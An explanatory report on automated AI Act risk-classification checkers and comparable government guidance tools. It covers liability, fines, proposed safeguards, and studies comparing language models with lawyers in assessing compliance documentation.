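The main outside review, by the research group World Privacy Forum (2024), traced how the questions and scoring had changed but did not measure accuracy. No auditor or researcher seems to have re-scored a sample of assessments against the actual systems, or counted the systems that lack a required assessment. It is therefore unknown whether the scores are too low, though the form gives departments several ways to understate them.

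### Simplified answers from the US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers the Interactive Tax Assistant for questions such as whether an expense is deductible. The taxpayer picks a topic and answers a series of questions, and the tool displays a response (Cauble 2026).

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, studied tools like this across the federal government from 2019 to 2023. Their paper *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) calls guidance *simplexity* when it makes complicated law look simple without showing what it has left out. In one of their examples, a recent graduate uses the Interactive Tax Assistant to find out whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. Cauble retells this example in *Exceptional Cases* (2025) as a case in which the tool's answer is more favourable than the law.

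This error can affect someone who answers every question correctly, unlike the error about substitutes. A missing question about profiling can have the same effect in an AI Act checker.

Simplified answers can also hurt people by being too strict. According to a review in Jotwell, the simplification does not always favour the taxpayer and can treat different types of taxpayer unequally. Someone who is wrongly told that a cost is not deductible will probably pay the extra tax, and neither the taxpayer nor the IRS will have a reason to look into it.

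The IRS makes no promise like HMRC's. Cauble writes that people misled by informal guidance have limited ability to get legal relief. Yet according to Procedurally Taxing's account of Blank and Osofsky's work, they may trust an automated answer more than a leaflet because it seems tailored to them. Blank and Osofsky (2023) also discuss the lack of archiving. Without an archive, a taxpayer who didn't save the page would struggle to show what the tool displayed when they filed their return.

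### How the three tools compare

| | CEST | Canada's AIA | Interactive Tax Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | HMRC, with its own lawyers | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, after consultation | IRS |
| Can users rely on the result? | Yes, if HMRC accepts that the answers are accurate | It sets the department's duties until a new assessment changes them | Generally not |
| Can the tool decline? | Yes, in about one case in five | No, and unknown answers get the lowest score | It covers only certain topics |
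| How errors came to light | HMRC's compliance checks, auditors, court cases and critics' tests | No systematic check of accuracy | Academic research |

HMRC wrote CEST and also takes hirers to court over workers' employment status, so critics have good reason to suspect that the tool's rules favour HMRC. Publishing the logic was a sensible response, because lawyers can now check the rules for bias. But the published logic doesn't help them find wrong answers entered by hirers, which caused most of the known tax bills.

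HMRC found those errors by comparing hirers' entries with their contracts and with how people actually worked. This took years, even for large government departments, and HMRC's early work concentrated on central government, so errors elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. Blank and Osofsky could study the IRS's tool without access to anyone's tax records, just as Tao and colleagues tested AI Act checkers with invented cases. But checking whether a company's answers about a real system are true requires access to its contracts and product.

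## Liability for a wrong classification, and the safeguards on offer

Unlike outside researchers, the agencies that enforce the AI Act can demand a company's files. If an agency examines the CV-ranking software and concludes that it was high-risk all along, the company that sells it must answer for the mistake, because the Act makes providers responsible for classifying their own systems. The Act does not shift that responsibility to the checker's vendor.

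### Records, corrections and fines

A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) derogation must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and give it to the national authority on request (Article 6(4)). The provider must also register itself and the system in a public EU database (Article 49(2)). The product manager's PDF could be part of the assessment, but its ticked boxes don't explain why ranking applicants should count as preparatory work or why it isn't profiling.

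The European Union's July 2026 amendment kept both duties but shortened the registration form. Providers still enter the system's intended purpose and the Article 6(3) condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the countries where they sell the system. A journalist will be able to see that a company claims the "preparatory" condition, but only an authority can request the company's reasons.

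Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly exempted from the high-risk requirements. An authority needs "sufficient reason" to think a system is high-risk before evaluating it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an unofficial copy of the text. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 80*, a summary, adds that the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states if the system is in use outside the authority's country. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

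Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For a large company, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Selling a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching a provider's duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

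For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, while one with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The amendment extended the lower limit to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, for the infringements in the last two rows.

Article 99 does not list failing to document the assessment or to register an exempt system, so each member state sets its own penalty for these breaches. The Commission's AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises, which include most of those built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying general-purpose model. It can fine the providers of these systems up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any applicable provision, whether or not Article 99 lists it. If Google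 sold a recruitment tool based on Gemini, a missing assessment could cost it far more than it would cost a rival that had licensed Gemini.

Responsibility can also move to a deployer that repurposes a product for a high-risk use. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Vendors now have a good reason to include this restriction in their terms, and customers to check for it.

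Article 99 has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and Article 80 since August 2026. But the high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027, so authorities have nothing yet to enforce against a provider like the manager's company.

### What a disclaimer does, and whether a report shows diligence

Tao and colleagues found disclaimers on six of the eight questionnaires they tested. If a user sues over a wrong tier, the vendor will cite the disclaimer, and national contract law will decide how much it protects the vendor. Disclaimers don't bind authorities, so users are equally liable under the Act whether or not their tool has one.

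A disclaimer also weakens the report as evidence. A company can hardly argue that it reasonably treated a result as a legal assessment if the same page carried a warning against doing so.

The report may still help when an authority sets a fine, because the authority must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A report dated before the launch shows that somebody considered the classification, and honest answers make deliberate circumvention less plausible. The report would probably help most if the product was unusual and the company had kept evidence for its answers. It would help much less with CV ranking, since the Commission gives that as an example of a high-risk use.

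The same report could also harm the company. If the log shows that someone changed the answer about profiling from "yes" to "no" the day before launch and gave no reason, that entry becomes evidence of intent. Sending an authority a PDF with a false answer might itself count as supplying incorrect information. In Britain, HMRC concluded that public bodies had not taken reasonable care when they answered HMRC's own questionnaire.

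No court has ruled on these points under the AI Act. The main open questions are:

- whether an authority can fine a provider that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time, since Article 80 allows for correction but the provider will have breached its high-risk duties until then;
- whether Article 80 covers a provider that decided Annex III never applied, since its text refers to systems exempted under Article 6(3);
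- how much a checker's report counts towards diligence;
- whether a disclaimer protects a vendor that charged for the tool and got the tier wrong.

### New York employers that judge their own coverage

Since July 2023, New York City has let companies decide for themselves whether its law on hiring software applies to them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached another way. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can argue that the tool's ranking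 is only one of several factors.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the result in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs wasn't covered. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

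The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance website. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

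Both studies show that employers could place themselves outside the law with little risk, though neither shows that any did so deliberately. The AI Act's register reduces this problem, but a provider that decides its product isn't an Annex III use stays off the register, just as the New York employers could place themselves outside the law.

A rough calculation shows how much detection matters. *AIReg-Bench* cites an estimate of €7,500 for assessing one high-risk system's compliance. For the company with a maximum fine of €120,000, this cost equals the expected fine if the chance of paying the maximum is 6.25%. New York's department found about 6% of the potential violations. The full high-risk duties cost more than the assessment, and few authorities will start with the maximum fine, so a company that cared only about money would comply only if the chance of detection were considerably higher.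 Most companies also care about their customers and reputation, but they still have a financial incentive to classify their systems as lower-risk.

### Six safeguards for companies that use a checker

#### Evidence for each answer

A company could require a supporting document for every flag, such as a page from the instructions for use, the current sales page, or a screenshot of what the recruiter sees. The manager would then have needed a document to support the answer that the task was only preparatory. The obvious one is the specification of how the software scores applicants, and a reviewer who read it would have asked whether the software profiles people.

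The best evidence on whether written notes help catch wrong answers comes from software that looks for gaps in compliance. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads each questionnaire answer together with a note about the evidence. If the answer is "yes" but the note contains a word like "roadmap" or "partially", the software doesn't treat the "yes" as conclusive. It treats a bare "N/A" on fairness as a gap, but accepts "N/A" with a note that the system doesn't use demographic data. This suggests that notes can expose doubtful answers. The study didn't test whether they prevent AI systems from being assigned to the wrong tier, and the person who gives a wrong answer usually writes the note as well.

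Asking for evidence only for answers that lower the tier would save much of the work. For the CV-ranking tool, those are the answers about Annex III, the exempt task and profiling.

#### An "undetermined" result that goes to a lawyer

A rule engine that can leave a tier unresolved would also send the case to a lawyer automatically. Automatic referral matters because few participants in the Siemens study opened the expert's contact details, even though many had found questions difficult.

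The UK's official employment status tool declines to answer in a fifth of cases and has stayed in use. Nobody has measured whether the hirers who got that result made better decisions. This safeguard could also fail, because product teams will soon stop choosing "don't know" if it delays a launch by three weeks. A company would need to watch for a sudden fall in undetermined results as well as for too many.

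#### Dated rules and new runs

Tao and colleagues recommend that each result record the date, the answers and the version of the rules, so that users can replay an assessment after the facts or the law change.

In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union moved machinery from one part of Annex I to another, so manufacturers will get most of their AI duties through the machinery law instead of directly from the AI Act. A checker with the 2024 rules could still correctly return "high-risk" for a safety component in a machine, but it would list duties from the wrong law. Updating the rules and rerunning the checker would fix that without new information from anyone. But old forms contain no answers about the new prohibitions on intimate images and abuse material, so somebody has to ask every product team new questions.

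Changes to the product are harder to notice. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes automated checks for one kind of change. In one of its two case studies, a company rebuilt its chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks, and the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software caught the first rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the documents with the earlier one. The same method would not detect that customers had started using the chatbot for a new purpose. It could monitor the sales pages and instructions that a company had attached as evidence and request a new classification when they changed, though nobody appears to have tried this.

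#### Scoring against an independent answer key

One possible safeguard is a test in which lawyers who had no part in writing the rules classify a set of system descriptions, and the vendor publishes how often its checker agrees with them. The Korean study of company status did something similar, but nobody has a comparable set of lawyers' answers for high-risk classification yet.

An answer key would need to include many high-risk systems to be a useful test of a checker. If a checker correctly flags all of 30 high-risk systems, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 high-risk systems without a miss. Even then, a high score would apply only to the answers on the test forms, and a hurried product manager may describe a real system differently.

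#### A blind second look at cleared systems

A second person would classify a random sample of the systems marked "not high-risk", without seeing the first person's answers or the result. This targets the errors the other safeguards are most likely to miss, because hardly anyone in a company has a reason to recheck a favourable result.

In the register of 200 systems from the section on auditors, the checker flagged 15 and cleared 185. If 10 of the cleared systems are actually high-risk, a random sample of 30 cleared systems has an 84% chance of including at least one of them. The sample is therefore likely to reveal a widespread problem, but even if the second person agrees with all 30 results, the company can't rule out that up to 16 of the 185 are wrong.

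Nobody has tested this with AI Act tools, and the pairs in the flight simulator experiment didn't work independently. The New York audit is closer to what a company would do. The auditors rechecked companies the department had already reviewed and found many more potential violations, although they weren't working blind and had more time and expertise. A second person with the same misunderstanding of "profiling" would confirm the error, so the reviewer should come from another part of the company or from outside it.

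#### A ban on using the result as proof

Tao and colleagues advise users to treat checkers as initial guidance, not as evidence of compliance. A company could turn this advice into a rule that staff may use the result to decide what to examine next, but may not cite it in a tender, a board report or an Article 6(4) assessment. That assessment would need its own reasoning, signed by someone who had read the Act.

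This is only a proposal, but it would do more than another warning because colleagues would have no occasion to rely on the PDF. It might go too far, since the log of answers is useful evidence of what the company knew and when. A sensible version would keep the answers and ban the tier label. The ban would be easier to enforce if the software exported the answers and open questions without a tier at the top.

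#### Costs and state of testing

The costs below are illustrative and assume 200 systems with eight flags each, 15 minutes to find evidence for a flag, two hours for a second classification and three hours for a lawyer's review.

| Safeguard | Tested? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each answer | Partly, on compliance gaps instead of tiers | 400 hours, or less if only some answers need it |
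| "Undetermined" result | In official use in the UK, but nobody has measured its effect on decisions | 120–240 lawyer hours if 20–40% of systems are unclear |
| Dated rules and new runs | Technical change alerts only, on two systems | Legal review after each amendment, plus 33 hours per new question at ten minutes a system |
| Independent answer key | For Korean company status, not for the AI Act | 450 lawyer hours for 300 descriptions, with three lawyers spending half an hour on each |
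| Blind second classification | No | 60 hours for a sample of 30 |
| Ban on use as proof | No | Few hours, but the company has to write a real assessment |

On these assumptions, the blind sample is the best first purchase for a large company. It costs less than most of the other safeguards, and it estimates the company's own error rate, which would help the company decide whether the rest are worth paying for. A company with three AI systems should probably skip the sample and have a lawyer look at all three.

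### Checking the duties instead of the label

Some researchers want software to check whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. All the proposals below start from a system that someone has already classified, so they don't help when a checker has wrongly cleared a product. They might reduce false assurance in companies that classified their systems correctly.

#### Choosing the numbers

Paul and Nandy turn the requirements into 43 pass/fail tests that run before and after each release of a product. The difficulty is that the Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness and gives no number, while a pass/fail test needs one. Their formula for the required pass rate in a set of simulated attacks is:

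threshold = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

If a provider's documentation claims that its chatbot withstands 95% of attacks, and the provider tolerates a drop of three points, the threshold is 92%. A provider that claims 85%, with the same tolerance, needs only 82%, unless the floor is higher. The floor is supposed to come from a published benchmark or an official standard, but there is no harmonised standard for robustness yet, so the provider in effect chooses the claim, the tolerance and the floor.

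Paul and Nandy accept that these are choices. Their software records each number with its source, so an assessor can dispute it, which is much better than hiding it in the code. But recording a choice doesn't remove all the ambiguity. One of their tests requires staff to review enough of the chatbot's answers to detect "a 5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. The company reviewed 50 of 12,000 answers a day, far too few to pass the test. But the requirement has two reasonable readings. If the aim is to see at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews are enough, so 50 is close. If the aim is to estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the company may need about 370.

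In the two case studies, the software reproduced all 12 problems that a manual expert audit had found. For the chatbot, this took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. The time saving is impressive, but two systems are a very small sample, and the paper doesn't report the number of false alarms. Its impact statement names misplaced confidence as the main risk, because a pass covers only the tests someone has written.

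#### Different defects behind similar answers

A questionnaire can also be too coarse to show what needs fixing. Driouich and colleagues describe three systems whose developers might give similar answers about accuracy. The first has no formal measure of accuracy. The second has been properly tested, but nobody monitors it in use. The third is monitored but has no threshold at which someone must act. If a form marks all three "partly compliant", their developers can't see from the result that they have different work to do.

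Their software sorts such gaps into types, using fixed rules where the evidence is clear and a language model otherwise. On 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, it reached an F1 score of 0.831, against 0.533 for the best alternative. It did especially well where the law sets a number. For example, the rule for log storage compares the stated period with the Act's six-month minimum, and was right every time.

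The test was small, and the answer key wasn't fully independent because two experts labelled the items using the researchers' own list of gap types. The researchers had also checked that list against questionnaires from six families of AI. The test systems came from six families too, so some of the test material may have shaped the rules.

#### Language models compared with lawyers

*AIReg-Bench* has a better answer key. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, each relating to one of five articles of the Act. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers compared ten language models' scores with the median human score.

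Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises larger differences more heavily. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models' kappas ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the middle score on all but seven extracts. A company could reasonably use a model like that to decide which documents a lawyer should read first.

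The lawyers themselves agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.651 on a different measure. They gave one credit-scoring system ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one generally stricter than the others and one more lenient, and leaving them out would have raised the score to 0.786. A company that relies on a single reviewer could therefore get a different answer depending on whom it hires.

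Some models also scored too generously. o3 mini scored 54% of the extracts higher than the lawyers' middle score and fewer than 2% lower, so a company that used it to approve documentation would often get false assurance. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less generous but worsened its overall agreement with the lawyers. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But even a model that agreed perfectly with the lawyers would only be assessing what a document claims, and a provider can write a convincing document that misdescribes its system.
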